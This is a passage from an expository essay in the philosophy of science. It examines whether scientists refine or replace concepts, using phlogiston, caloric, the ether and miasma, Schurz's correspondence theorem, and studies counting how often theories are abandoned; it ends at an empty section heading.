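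Sankey replies that Davidson's argument counts only against total failure of translation. Scientists on both sides of a revolution share a natural language, which they can use to explain why a term from one theory has no counterpart in the technical vocabulary of the other. They can also understand a term without translating it, as children understand their first words. Kuhn's later thesis therefore avoids Davidson's objection, but it claims much less than many readers took from the 1962 book.

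Davidson's conclusion also limits replacement. If he is right, no speaker we could interpret has replaced all our concepts, though such a speaker might have replaced any particular one. For example, someone could agree with a reader of the almanac about roads, horses and the weather, yet have no concept that matches "lucky day".

### Comparing predictions

Feyerabend sometimes went further than Kuhn, writing that incommensurable theories may have no comparable consequences. He thought that even a report that a ball fell means different things to an Aristotelian and a Newtonian. Sankey discusses the objection that if two theories never contradict each other, they are not rivals, and scientists have no reason to choose between them.

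Feyerabend's account of Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, shows how scientists choose between theories. The jittering violates the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics, but experimenters could not prove this directly, because they could not track a particle's exact motion and measure minute transfers of heat. Einstein instead used the theory of molecules to predict the statistics of the jittering, and Jean Perrin's experiments supported the prediction. Kuhn repeatedly insisted that incommensurable theories can be compared. Astronomers did not have to agree on the meaning of "mass" before comparing Newton's theory with Einstein's on the orbit of Mercury, which turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory allows.

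Replacement requires translation to fail so thoroughly that not even a rough rule leads back to the old concept, a more complete failure than Kuhn claimed for Newton's mass or Ptolemy's planets. To show that scientists replaced a concept, a historian would therefore have to look for such a rule and explain why none exists. Replacement does not require predictions to be incomparable, since the traveller with the almanac switched to weather forecasts by comparing their predictions with the almanac's. Nor does it require any meaning to shift, since "lucky day" can mean what it always meant after everyone has stopped using it.

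## Three abandoned concepts: phlogiston, caloric and the ether

Phlogiston, caloric and the ether are the best-known things that scientists once believed in and later decided did not exist. All three belonged to theories that made correct predictions, some of them surprising. If scientists have ever replaced an abstraction rather than refining it, they probably did so in these cases.

Philosophers used these cases to argue about scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true. Putnam had defended realism by saying that any other view makes the success of science a miracle. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, answered with theories that worked well although their central terms referred to nothing, including theories of phlogiston and the ether. He also named theories, such as Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents, that failed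 for decades although they posited real things. He attacked the claim that later theories preserve earlier ones as limiting cases. According to Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, Laudan thought that the good examples of this came mainly from mechanics. Chemistry, heat and light are therefore a harder test of that claim than Newton's laws.

### Phlogiston

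Johann Becher and Georg Stahl developed the phlogiston theory in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. They held that everything that burns contains phlogiston and releases it when it burns. Many metals turn to powder when heated in air, a process called calcination. Chemists called the powder a calx and concluded that a metal consists of calx and phlogiston. Charcoal burns almost completely away, so they took it to be rich in phlogiston. The theory could then explain reduction, in which heating a calx with charcoal restores the metal, as the charcoal giving its phlogiston to the calx. It also explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar, since the air was thought to absorb only a limited amount of phlogiston.

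In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned far more brightly than in ordinary air. He reasoned that the gas contained almost no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more of it, and he named it dephlogisticated air. Antoine Lavoisier later named it oxygen.

Priestley made his most striking prediction in 1783. He believed at the time that inflammable air, now called hydrogen, was phlogiston, so he predicted that a calx surrounded by it would absorb it and become metal. When he used a large lens to heat red lead, a calx of lead, in inflammable air, the gas disappeared and the calx turned into lead.

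The theory's weakness was that metals become heavier when they turn into calxes, although they were supposed to lose phlogiston. 100 grams of mercury yield about 108 grams of red calx. In Priestley's experiment, the red lead should have lost about 9% of its weight while supposedly absorbing phlogiston. Lavoisier explained the loss by arguing that oxygen from the calx had combined with the inflammable air to form water. Priestley had not noticed any water because he had collected the gas over water. He found it when he repeated the experiment over mercury.

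This did not refute the theory outright, as the philosopher Hasok Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, emphasizes. A few chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, but most defenders accepted that a metal absorbs something from the air while it gives off phlogiston. Richard Kirwan thought the metal absorbed water or fixed air (carbon dioxide), depending on the temperature. Experimenters found no fixed air in calxes that were free of carbon, and Kirwan eventually gave up the theory. Henry Cavendish produced a better version in 1784. He proposed that inflammable air is water with added phlogiston and that dephlogisticated air is water without its phlogiston. If C stands for calx, P for phlogiston and W for water, then calcination becomes

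(C + P) + (W − P) = C + W.

A metal gains exactly the weight of the gas it absorbs, whatever phlogiston weighs. Cavendish thought it would be very hard to decide by experiment between his own account and Lavoisier's.

Lavoisier's theory had serious faults too. He thought oxygen was the source of all acidity, but hydrochloric acid contains none. He also thought the heat of a fire came out of oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns well without any gas around it. Chang lists 24 chemists and natural philosophers who resisted Lavoisier's system or tried to stay neutral. He also cites Douglas Allchin's finding that many chemists used both concepts, oxygen to account for weights and phlogiston to account for what we would call energy.

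In later work Chang argues that chemists dropped phlogiston too early. In phlogiston theory, metals resemble one another because they all contain phlogiston. Lavoisier listed each metal as a separate element and could not explain the resemblance. Physicists explained it around 1900 by attributing the shine and conductivity of metals to electrons that move freely through them. Nobody can test what would have happened if chemists had kept phlogiston, but the example shows that observers can measure better than their predecessors and still lose an explanation that later proves partly right.

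*Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames* (Schurz and Votsis, 2014) compares the two theories reaction by reaction. The table adapts that comparison and adds the movement of electrons in each reaction.

| Reaction | Phlogiston theory | Modern chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Heating a metal in air | The metal gives phlogiston to the air and leaves calx | The metal gives electrons to oxygen and forms an oxide |
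| Dissolving a metal in acid | The metal gives off phlogiston as inflammable air and leaves a salt | The metal gives electrons to hydrogen ions, which become hydrogen gas |
| Heating a calx with charcoal | Charcoal gives phlogiston to the calx | Carbon gives electrons to the metal ions |
| Heating a calx in inflammable air | The calx absorbs phlogiston from the gas | Hydrogen gives electrons to the metal ions and forms water |

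In every row, losing phlogiston corresponds to giving up electrons and gaining it to accepting them, though "giving up" is loose where atoms share electrons unequally. A modern chemist can therefore work out which substances a phlogiston theorist would have said were losing phlogiston. But phlogiston itself has no counterpart in modern chemistry. It was not always hydrogen, since charcoal also supplied it. It was not electrons either, because the electrons that a burning metal gives up stay in the calx with the oxygen, whereas phlogiston was supposed to escape.

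The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that what such terms referred to varied with the occasion. When Priestley described how it felt to breathe dephlogisticated air, he was referring to oxygen, because that was what he had breathed. When he meant air without the substance that burning bodies give off, he was referring to nothing. On this reading, a translator has to ask what prompted each statement. The word "phlogiston" itself never refers to anything. Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, also allows that some of the theory's central terms refer, but he thinks reference is the wrong thing to ask about. He holds that the theory succeeded because it partly captured the network of causes and laws that connects these reactions.

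Doppelt (2012), in *Does Structural Realism Provide the Best Explanation of the Predictive Success*, objects that this account assumes the truth of modern chemistry, which explains the old theory's success better than the account does. His objection matters to the realism debate, but not to whether the old concept is recoverable, because that question already starts from the new theory.

### Caloric

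Lavoisier removed phlogiston from chemistry but put another invisible substance, caloric, near the top of his table of elements. Caloric was a weightless fluid whose particles repelled one another and attracted ordinary matter. Adding caloric to a body pushed its particles apart, which explained why most things expand when heated. Caloric flowed from hot bodies to cold ones until they reached the same temperature.

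Caloric's most useful property was that it could not be created or destroyed, so the caloric a warm body loses must equal what its cooler surroundings gain. A kilogram of water at 80 °C and another at 20 °C should mix to give two kilograms at 50 °C, and they very nearly do. Joseph Black found that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. To preserve conservation, he proposed that caloric combines with the ice in a latent form that a thermometer cannot detect, and that freezing releases it. Melting a kilogram of ice takes as much heat as warming a kilogram of water by 80 °C, so equal weights of ice at 0 °C and water at 80 °C end as water at about 0 °C.

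Pierre-Simon Laplace also used caloric theory to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound. Newton's formula, which he derived from the pressure and density of air, gives 280 metres per second at 0 °C, but sound travels at 331. Laplace argued that a sound wave compresses air too quickly for heat to escape, and that the compression turns latent caloric into sensible caloric, which warms the air and makes it push back harder. He multiplied Newton's result by the square root of γ, the ratio of the heat needed to warm air at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume. With the modern value of 1.40 for γ, the result is 331 metres per second.

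In 1824 Sadi Carnot compared a steam engine to a water wheel. He thought that caloric did work as it fell from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, and that all of it reached the condenser. He concluded that an ideal engine's efficiency depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance drives it. That conclusion remains a basic law of thermodynamics, though his assumption that no caloric was lost was false.

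Heat from friction was a problem for the caloric theory. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produces heat for as long as the boring continues, which is hard to explain if the metal only releases caloric that it already contains. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much mechanical work produces a given amount of heat, about 4.2 joules per calorie. Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, say that scientists dropped caloric around the middle of the nineteenth century, less because of unexplained results than because of the growing success of the rival theory, in which heat is the motion of particles.

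Modern physics replaces caloric with two quantities, energy and entropy. When bodies exchange heat without doing work, energy behaves like caloric, since one body gains what the other loses. In Carnot's engine, some of the heat becomes work. An ideal engine that takes 1,000 joules from a boiler at 500 kelvin does 400 joules of work and releases 600 joules to a condenser at 300 kelvin. Heat divided by temperature is the same at both ends, 2 joules per kelvin. This quantity is entropy, and the physicist Hugh Callendar argued in 1911 that it was what Carnot had been describing. But entropy cannot replace caloric in the mixing experiment, where it increases by about 36 joules per kelvin. Newton's mass also corresponds to two quantities in relativity, but those agree at low speeds. Energy and entropy have different units, so a physicist has to know which experiment a caloric theorist was discussing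 before deciding which to calculate.

The philosopher Stathis Psillos defended realism by arguing that caloric theorists did not need a material fluid to get their best results. For example, Laplace's correction to the speed of sound requires only that the air exchanges no heat with its surroundings while the wave passes. Scientists could therefore drop the fluid and keep the parts of the theory that produced those results. Chang objected that Laplace explained the warming by the release of caloric, and that removing caloric leaves little except the observed regularities. In his article on phlogiston, he adds that Lavoisier gave caloric the first chapter of his 1789 textbook, and he dismisses Lavoisier's remarks about not needing it to be real as the usual lip service. Votsis and Schurz reply that more than regularities survives. In both the caloric and the modern theory, adding heat increases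 an outward push inside a body, which expands it. They also see a resemblance between Black's latent caloric and modern physics, where heat added to melting ice becomes potential energy, though they admit that Black's own mechanism was an ad hoc guess.

Whether Laplace needed caloric is a question about how he reasoned, and a physicist can reproduce his numbers and Black's either way. But no amount of caloric is correct for Rumford's cannon, because the heat there does not behave like a conserved fluid.

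### The ether

In the early nineteenth century, interference experiments convinced many physicists that light is a wave. They assumed that a wave needs a medium to travel through, and they called this medium the ether. The behaviour of light in certain crystals implied that it vibrates at right angles to its path, as waves in a solid can, so Augustin Fresnel treated the ether as an elastic solid. Siméon Poisson deduced from Fresnel's theory of light that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre. He considered this absurd, but François Arago tested the prediction and saw the spot.

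Fresnel also worked out how much light a transparent surface reflects. Suppose light meets the surface at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside at an angle t. The reflected wave's amplitude, as a fraction of the incoming wave's, has magnitude

sin(i − t) / sin(i + t)

for light that vibrates parallel to the surface. For light that vibrates at right angles to this, the formula has tangents in place of sines. Squaring the amplitudes gives the share of the light reflected. For ordinary glass and an angle of 60°, the formulas give about 17.7% and 0.2%, which is why polarizing sunglasses can remove most of the glare from a window or a pond. Fresnel derived them by considering how fast the molecules of the ether move on the two sides of the surface.

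In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell identified light as a wave in electric and magnetic fields. Fresnel's equations follow from Maxwell's theory if field strength replaces the speed of the ether's molecules. The philosopher John Worrall, in *How to Remain (Reasonably) Optimistic*, replied directly to Laudan's use of the ether. His more influential proposal, structural realism (1989), is that science gives us reliable knowledge of the structure of the unobservable world but not of the things that have that structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* quotes him as saying that more than empirical success carried over from Fresnel to Maxwell, but less than Fresnel's full mechanism. Worrall admitted that the case was unusually neat because the equations survived unchanged. More often, old equations survive only as limiting cases of new ones.

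Maxwell still believed in an ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it. They split a beam of light, sent the two halves along perpendicular paths about 11 metres long, and recombined them to form a pattern of bright and dark fringes. If the Earth moves through the ether at 30 kilometres per second, turning the apparatus through a right angle should shift the pattern by about 0.4 of a fringe. They found a shift of at most about 0.02. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz reconciled the ether with this result by proposing that objects shrink slightly along their direction of motion through it, by about five parts in a billion for the Earth. Albert Einstein derived the same contraction in 1905 without assuming an ether.

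Lorentz's final theory and special relativity make the same predictions, but only Lorentz's has a true speed through the ether. A physicist who uses relativity cannot calculate that speed, even roughly. Astronomers can measure the Earth's speed relative to the radiation left over from the early universe, about 370 kilometres per second, but it has no effect on the speed of light and so cannot substitute for a speed through the ether. Of all the quantities in these three theories, the speed through the ether is the clearest case of replacement, and nobody ever managed to measure it. Physicists still use the amplitude of Fresnel's waves, whose square gives the brightness of a beam.

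### Schurz's correspondence theorem

Schurz's theorem gives conditions under which parts of a successful theory must survive in its successor. To illustrate, suppose chemists heat samples in air to see whether they turn to calx, and put samples in acid to see whether they dissolve and give off inflammable air. Phlogiston theorists say that a sample reacts in each of these ways if and only if it is rich in phlogiston. They can therefore heat a sample and predict how it will react in acid, even if nobody has tested it in acid before.

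The theorem has four conditions:

- Both theories describe the tests and their results in a shared vocabulary that belongs to neither theory.
- The old theory links one of its theoretical expressions, such as "rich in phlogiston", to a characteristic result in each of at least two kinds of test. It therefore predicts the result of one test from the result of another.
- The new theory makes the same predictions, and it does so through its own theoretical description of the sample.
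- Neither theory's description of a sample implies anything about which tests people will perform on it. Schurz calls such theories causally normal.

If these conditions hold, the new theory contains an expression that applies to exactly the same samples as the old expression throughout the range of the tests. The two theories may differ in any other way. Within that range, any two new expressions that match the old one must also match each other.

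The proof is roughly as follows. In the new theory, a sample that turns to calx when heated fits some description D, and any sample that fits D will dissolve if put in acid. A sample that does not turn to calx when heated fits another description, E, and any sample that fits E will not dissolve. If some possible sample fitted neither D nor E, the new theory would imply that nobody will ever heat it, since heating would have to produce one result or the other. If a sample fitted both, the theory would imply that nobody will ever put it in acid. The requirement of causal normality rules out both implications, so every sample fits exactly one of the two descriptions. D is therefore a single property that gives the same results in the same tests as richness in phlogiston.

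Schurz's theorem, like the one on natural latents, concerns a concept that several separate observations reveal, but it uses strict logic and makes no allowance for error. This matters for copper, which turns to calx in hot air but gives off no hydrogen in hydrochloric acid, because it holds its electrons more tightly than hydrogen does. Modern chemistry therefore does not predict that everything that turns to calx will also release hydrogen, and chemists would have to choose the tests more carefully for the theorem to apply. Schurz notes that the theorem also covers measured quantities, so a graded scale may work where a yes-or-no concept fails.

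Schurz matches richness in phlogiston with electropositivity, the tendency to give up electrons. He matches dephlogistication with giving electrons to a bonding partner, and phlogistication with accepting them. He argues that the term "phlogiston" produced no predictions by itself, because the theory's tests did not determine what phlogiston was. The theorem preserves "release of phlogiston" as a single unit, with its links to experimental results, but not the claim that the release consists of a substance leaving the metal. Schurz calls the links the concept's outer structure and the claim about the substance its inner structure. He thinks present theories are in a similar position. Physicists have measured protons in so many ways that they are confident protons exist, but they cannot isolate the quarks of which protons supposedly consist.

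Schurz matches the speed of the ether's molecules to the strength of the electromagnetic field, and the amount of caloric in a body to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Melting ice takes in caloric while the average kinetic energy of its molecules stays the same, so the match for caloric can't be exact, and total energy is a better match.

The theorem excludes concepts that explain only one kind of result. Schurz's example is Aristotle's physics, which had a separate cause for each kind of motion. Each cause predicts nothing beyond the motion it was introduced to explain, so Newton's theory need not contain a counterpart. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover speed through the ether, which no test revealed. The counterpart also need not be simple. The description D might be a long list of every molecular structure that happens to pass both tests, which would be recoverable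 but of no other use to chemists. Chemists use electropositivity constantly, but the theorem does not guarantee that a counterpart will be so useful.

### Newman's objection

Structural realists hold that the structure of an old theory survives even if its objects do not. But unrelated systems often share the same structure. A weight bouncing on a spring and a current oscillating in a simple circuit obey the same equation, with the spring's stretch in place of the circuit's charge. Yet nobody could calculate the charge in a circuit by measuring a spring that isn't connected to it. So even if two theories share equations, we may not be able to recover the quantities of one from those of the other.

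The mathematician Max Newman made a more radical version of this point in 1928. As *A Brief Intro* explains, Bertrand Russell had argued the year before that we can infer the structure of the physical world from our perceptions, but not its intrinsic character. Newman replied that a claim about structure alone has almost no content. Suppose a theory is that there are three hidden things, and that some relation holds from the first to the second and from the second to the third. In logic, a relation is a set of ordered pairs, so any three things can be related in this way. For a teacup, the Moon and last Tuesday, the pairs (teacup, Moon) and (Moon, last Tuesday) make up such a relation. The theory is therefore true provided the world contains at least three things.

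The objection applies to the explanation of thermal expansion that survived. In both theories, more heat means more outward push and more volume. But the same pattern holds at a party, where more guests mean more noise and more complaints from the neighbours. If scientists kept only this pattern, very little of the explanation survived.

Structural realists usually reply that the relations must be real causal or physical ones, or that the theory must connect the hidden things to observations. Requiring connections to observations does not help much if any set of pairs still counts as a relation, because the structural claim is then true whenever the theory's observable predictions are correct and the world contains enough things. Requiring real relations answers Newman's objection, but it means claiming to know more about the hidden things than their structure. Stemeroff (2022) notes that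 retained structure supports realism only if both theories use it to represent the same reality. Otherwise, as Psillos put it, scientists may have kept the structure merely for practical reasons, since reusing equations saves effort.

Newman's objection weakens Schurz's theorem less, because the theorem requires more than the existence of some relation. The old concept's counterpart must be an expression in the new theory's own vocabulary, and it must account for the same results in the same tests on the same samples. Fresnel's equations meet this standard, unlike a set of pairs involving teacups, because his theory and Maxwell's both use them to predict the brightness of the same beam. The continuity between old and new concepts therefore depends on the measurements that connect them, and the equations are useful for stating those connections precisely.

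### The miasma theory of disease

Structural realists take almost all their examples from physics. Tulodziecki (2016), in *Structural realism beyond physics*, tested the view on medicine. In the mid-nineteenth century, many physicians and officials believed that rotting organic matter gives off miasma, a poisonous air that causes disease. Germ theory replaced this account, and miasma does not exist.

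William Farr, a statistician at the General Register Office in London, used miasma theory to make quantitative predictions. If miasma rises from low, damp ground and thins as it spreads, cholera should kill fewer people at higher altitudes. After the epidemic of 1848–49, he grouped London's districts by height above the Thames and found that he could approximate the death rates of the higher groups by dividing the rate for the lowest group by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

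| Height above the Thames | Cholera deaths per 10,000 people | Farr's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 feet | 102 | 102 |
| 20–40 feet | 65 | 51 |
| 40–60 feet | 34 | 34 |
| 60–80 feet | 27 | 26 |
| 80–100 feet | 22 | 20 |
| 100 feet | 17 | 17 |

The pattern also held when Farr divided London into smaller areas, and the health officer of Liverpool reported similar results there. Farr made other successful predictions. When rinderpest, a deadly cattle disease, struck Britain in 1865, a leading politician warned of an incalculable calamity, but Farr correctly calculated that the outbreak would soon peak and decline.

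Modern epidemiologists have kept many of Farr's findings about the rise and fall of epidemics as limiting cases of more general equations, along with his relations between death rates, age and population density. But later cholera epidemics did not follow his elevation law, and epidemiologists abandoned it. Differences in water supply between high and low districts explain only a fraction of the law's success. Tulodziecki says that researchers also dropped many of Farr's other relations, mostly about the environment and personal characteristics, including some that had made novel predictions.

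The philosophers Steven French and James Ladyman had said that structural realism would be refuted by a theory that made successful novel predictions, that scientists later rejected, and whose successful structure did not survive. Tulodziecki argues that the miasma theory meets this description. Structural realists could reply that the elevation law was not the right kind of structure, but then they need a way to identify the right kind in advance. The structure survives if they describe the two theories loosely enough, as saying that conditions in the environment contribute to disease, but not if they describe them in detail.

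The case does not contradict Schurz's theorem, because the theorem requires the newer theory to reproduce the older one's predictions, and germ theory does not reproduce those of the elevation law. But it does show that this requirement is a substantial assumption. Newer theories often retain their predecessors' successes, but germ theory gave this one up because it turned out to depend on the circumstances of particular epidemics. The concept of miasma concentration, which Farr estimated from a district's height, lost its connection to the death rate at the same time. A modern epidemiologist could still use a map to estimate where Farr would have expected the most miasma, but could not do so from germ theory's account of how cholera spreads. In 1852 the elevation law was among the most precise and successful of Farr's laws, and he had no way to tell that it would not last.

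## Counting how many scientific terms and theories last

Phlogiston, caloric, the ether and miasma show that scientists sometimes abandon a concept, but not how often, because philosophers picked these cases for their drama. Many philosophers still generalize from such cases. Their argument, known as the pessimistic induction, is that most successful past theories turned out to be false, so most present ones probably will too. To test the premise, someone has to count theories, and must decide which to sample, which of those scientists have abandoned, and what total to divide by.

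The measured rate of theory change depends on whether one divides by the number of theories or the number of fields. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, imagines 100 scientific fields that each accept one theory at a time. If every field has changed its theory three times, scientists have abandoned 300 of the 400 theories they ever accepted, or 75%. If a third of the fields have changed theory once and the rest never, scientists have abandoned 33 of 133 theories, or 25%, but there have been 33 changes for every 100 fields. An abandoned share of 25% does not imply that most present theories will fail, but it does suggest that some will, and nobody knows which.

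### Mizrahi's random samples

Moti Mizrahi objected that the twelve entries on Laudan's list were not a random sample. He first drew 40 theories and 40 laws at random from reference works and found that scientists still accepted most of them. Another philosopher, K. Brad Wray, called this work preliminary. Mizrahi responded in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* by sampling posits, the things and processes that exist according to a theory.

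| Where he searched | Matches | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries of physics and chemistry, and a companion to the history of science | 1,046 entries | 40 | 32 accepted, 3 abandoned, 5 debated |
| Life science articles, 1982–2016 | 987 articles | 50 | 32 current posits |
| Physics articles, 1983–2016 | 191 articles | 50 | 42 current posits |

Only the reference books yield a rate of abandonment, because Mizrahi lists only the current posits from the articles. Those articles also date from the last few decades, when scientists were unlikely to posit caloric. In the reference books, scientists had kept 80% of the posits and abandoned 7.5% (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis). With a sample of only 40, the true share abandoned could plausibly be between 2% and 20%, which is still far from "most".

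The share depends on some doubtful classifications. Mizrahi classed epigenesis as abandoned. This is the view that an embryo forms its parts gradually instead of growing from a complete miniature, and modern biologists are much closer to it than to its old rival. Reclassifying it would cut the abandoned share to 5%. Mizrahi also classed jumping genes as debated, although biologists accept that some stretches of DNA move around the genome. He classed the multiverse as debated in one sample and current in another.

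A more serious problem is that dictionaries of physics and chemistry mainly serve people who use present-day science. They include phlogiston and caloric, as Mizrahi points out, but are unlikely to include an obscure term that vanished with an obscure theory. The sample therefore probably understates how much scientists have abandoned.

The sample also counts names rather than concepts. "Oxidation" counts as kept, but it once meant combining with oxygen, and chemists now use it for any loss of electrons, even without oxygen. Mizrahi considers the objection that terms such as "planet" have changed what they refer to, and replies that a few examples do not show that such shifts are common. He also appeals to the causal theory of reference, but that theory does not settle whether an old concept can be recovered.

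Mizrahi also searched the JSTOR archive of journal articles, where "oxygen" long ago became more common than "phlogiston", and "molecule" more common than "caloric". These pairs compare known successes with known failures, so they show that some posits have lasted two centuries, but not what proportion have.

### Fahrbach: most scientific work is recent

Fahrbach accepts that scientists abandoned the theories on Laudan's list, but argues that the list reveals little about today's best theories because its failures are old. He measures scientific work by the number of journal articles, which has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. If the number of articles per year doubles every d years, the share of all articles that appeared in the last t years is

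1 − 1/2^(t/d).

With a doubling time of 20 years, 75% of all articles published by 2010 had appeared since 1970. From estimates of actual article numbers, Fahrbach calculates that at least 95% of all scientific work took place after 1915 and at least 80% after 1950. Scientists had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list during the first 5% of all scientific work, more than a century before Fahrbach wrote. Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, give a shorter doubling time of 10 to 15 years since 1900. Even at 15 years, the formula implies that about 97% of all articles published by 2026 appeared after 1950.

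More scientific work matters if it tests theories harder. *Theory Change and Degrees of Success* (Fahrbach, 2011) gives the periodic table as an example. The number of known chemical substances has doubled about every 13 years for two centuries, and each new substance is a weak test of the table. Instruments have improved even faster than the workforce has grown. In 1908 astronomers at Harvard completed a catalogue of 45,000 stars, whereas the Sloan Digital Sky Survey has measured hundreds of millions of stars, galaxies and quasars. Fahrbach concludes that our best theories have passed far more tests than the phlogiston and caloric theories did.

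He then looks for failures among the most successful theories of the last 50 to 80 years and finds practically none. Evolution, the germ theory of disease and the conservation of mass-energy have all lasted. This test is partly circular, since a theory that failed in 1970 would not be among today's best. He avoids some of this problem by checking the theories scientists now hold on the subjects in Laudan's list, such as burning, heat and the motions of the planets. Those theories have been stable for decades, though for some entries, such as the four humours of ancient medicine, he could not identify which modern theory succeeded them.

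Fahrbach admits that "most successful" is still vague, and this makes counterexamples hard to judge. Most geologists denied until the 1960s that continents move. Whether that counts against Fahrbach depends on how successful the old view was, and he has no scale for measuring that.

### Whether recent theories have had time to fail

Newton's mechanics went unrivalled for about two centuries, and many present theories are much younger. If scientists were equally likely to abandon a concept in any year, and abandoned half of their concepts within 200 years, they would still be using 81% of those introduced 60 years ago. An 80% survival rate among fairly young concepts is therefore compatible with nearly all of them eventually disappearing. Fahrbach himself notes that some fields with stable theories may be unstable in ways that have not yet shown.

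Fahrbach answers that theories fail because of tests, not the passage of time, so 60 recent years count for more than all earlier centuries. This assumes that the number of articles is a good measure of the number of tests. Physics World describes a study that used a different index and found that knowledge has grown roughly linearly, with "no significant change in the rate of human knowledge acquisition". If serious tests had also accumulated at a constant rate since 1700, less than a quarter of them would have happened after 1950, compared with at least 80% by Fahrbach's measure. The true share is probably between the two and differs from field to field.

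### Stanford: theories that nobody had thought of

Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of, but this is unreliable if they have overlooked a better theory. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2015) argues that they have done so repeatedly. Darwin, for example, supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and carry that part's traits to the offspring. Neither he nor his contemporaries considered the kind of explanation that later biologists adopted, although it would have fitted the evidence they had.

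Fahrbach's figures don't directly rebut this argument, because Stanford generalizes about scientists, not theories. Today's scientists are probably no more imaginative than Darwin, even if their theories are far better tested than those of 1850. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber replied that a large, well-connected community may find alternatives that no individual would.

Stanford answers that modern communities are more vulnerable than earlier ones. Gentlemen of independent means could pursue odd ideas, but professional scientists need their colleagues' approval for jobs and, since the Second World War, for grants. He cites a 1977 experiment in which referees gave higher ratings to the methods and data of papers that agreed with their presumed views. In another, from 2000, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above invented studies of unorthodox treatments, though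 the evidence was equally strong. Both experiments show a bias towards familiar ideas, but neither shows that the bias has grown or has kept a better theory hidden.

Scientists' conservatism could also explain the stability that Fahrbach observes. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from six decades. They scored a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it drew on, and the average score has fallen. Other researchers dispute the measure. Even if the fall is real, it could mean that scientists have stopped looking for radical alternatives or that fewer good ones remain.

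Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives gives a reason to expect new fundamental theories, but it also leaves open whether those theories will refine old concepts or replace them. Nobody had thought of relativity in 1800, yet once physicists had it, they could still recover Newton's quantities from it.

### Claims that may be safe

In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), Peter Vickers asks which individual claims, rather than whole theories, will last. He proposes that a claim is safe if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse community of relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact. He says that scientists have never overturned a claim that met this standard. His 30 examples include the claims that smoking causes cancer and that humans evolved from apes that lived several million years ago.

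These claims are safe partly because they leave out so much. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers explains that one can word a claim to be neutral about details that might change. The claim that smoking causes cancer will stand even if oncologists revise their account of how it does so, or how they classify cancers. Many detailed accounts of the disease would make it true, so a coarse claim like this can outlast several theories that explain it.

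Nineteenth-century physics is the hardest case for Vickers, because physicists then might have agreed almost unanimously that Newton's laws were established facts. He replies that this community was not diverse, since it consisted of a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries, and that he can make his criterion as strict as he likes because it is only meant to be sufficient. But the stricter the criterion, the fewer claims have ever met it, and most of those claims have had only a few decades to be overturned, because large, international scientific communities are so recent. Few people have measured scientific agreement directly. In a 2023 trial, *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, 30 philosophers and social scientists emailed 20,085 scientists a single statement to rate on a five-point scale.

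Single results in medicine are at the other extreme. Fahrbach cites a review by John Ioannidis of 49 clinical studies that each had more than 1,000 citations and reported that a treatment worked. Later studies that were at least as large and well designed contradicted 16% of them and found weaker effects for another 16%. One of the contradicted findings was that hormone pills protect women from heart disease after the menopause. Samuel Ruhmkorff argues in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* that this kind of record justifies pessimism about medicine, but that pessimism about particular fields does not add up to pessimism about science as a whole.

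### Tracking words by computer

Text mining could in principle let researchers study millions of documents instead of small samples. In *Beyond frequency measures*, Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn (2026) compared astrophysics abstracts from 2010 and 2024, and language processing abstracts from 2010 and 2020. They used a language model to convert each use of a term, in context, into a list of numbers, and measured how much these lists differed between the two dates. Experts who also assessed the terms judged that the meaning had changed for 133 of 498 candidate terms in astrophysics (27%) and 131 of 390 in language processing (34%).

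These shares are not rates for scientific vocabulary in general, because Liu and colleagues favoured terms that had become more common and so would have missed most dying ones. Some candidates were also not technical terms at all. The judgments were unreliable too. A second expert who reviewed 215 of the language-processing terms agreed with the first on 58% of them, and on only 30% where a change of meaning was at issue. The language model's best measure did no better than counting how much more often people used a word. The experts had marked as changed 30 of the 50 astrophysics terms that the model's measure ranked highest, and 31 of the 50 that the count ranked highest.

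Aguilar-Valdez and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2026), in *Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks*, studied the end of phlogiston in 2,337 Royal Society texts from the 1750s to the 1800s. They selected texts with vocabulary related to the discovery of oxygen and used a program to group words that tended to occur together. In the 1780s, the leading word in the relevant group was "air". By the 1800s, "acid" was the leading word, "oxygen" had joined the group, and "calx" and "phlogiston" had dropped out.

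The words "calx" and "phlogiston" disappeared together, but chemists kept the concept of a calx under the name "oxide" and dropped the concept of phlogiston. Aguilar-Valdez and Degaetano-Ortlieb distinguish a new word for an old concept from a new system of kinds, but their study measures only changes in vocabulary. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) lists, among the field's unsolved problems, the question of when a shift in text reflects a break between concepts.

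### What survival rate the counts support

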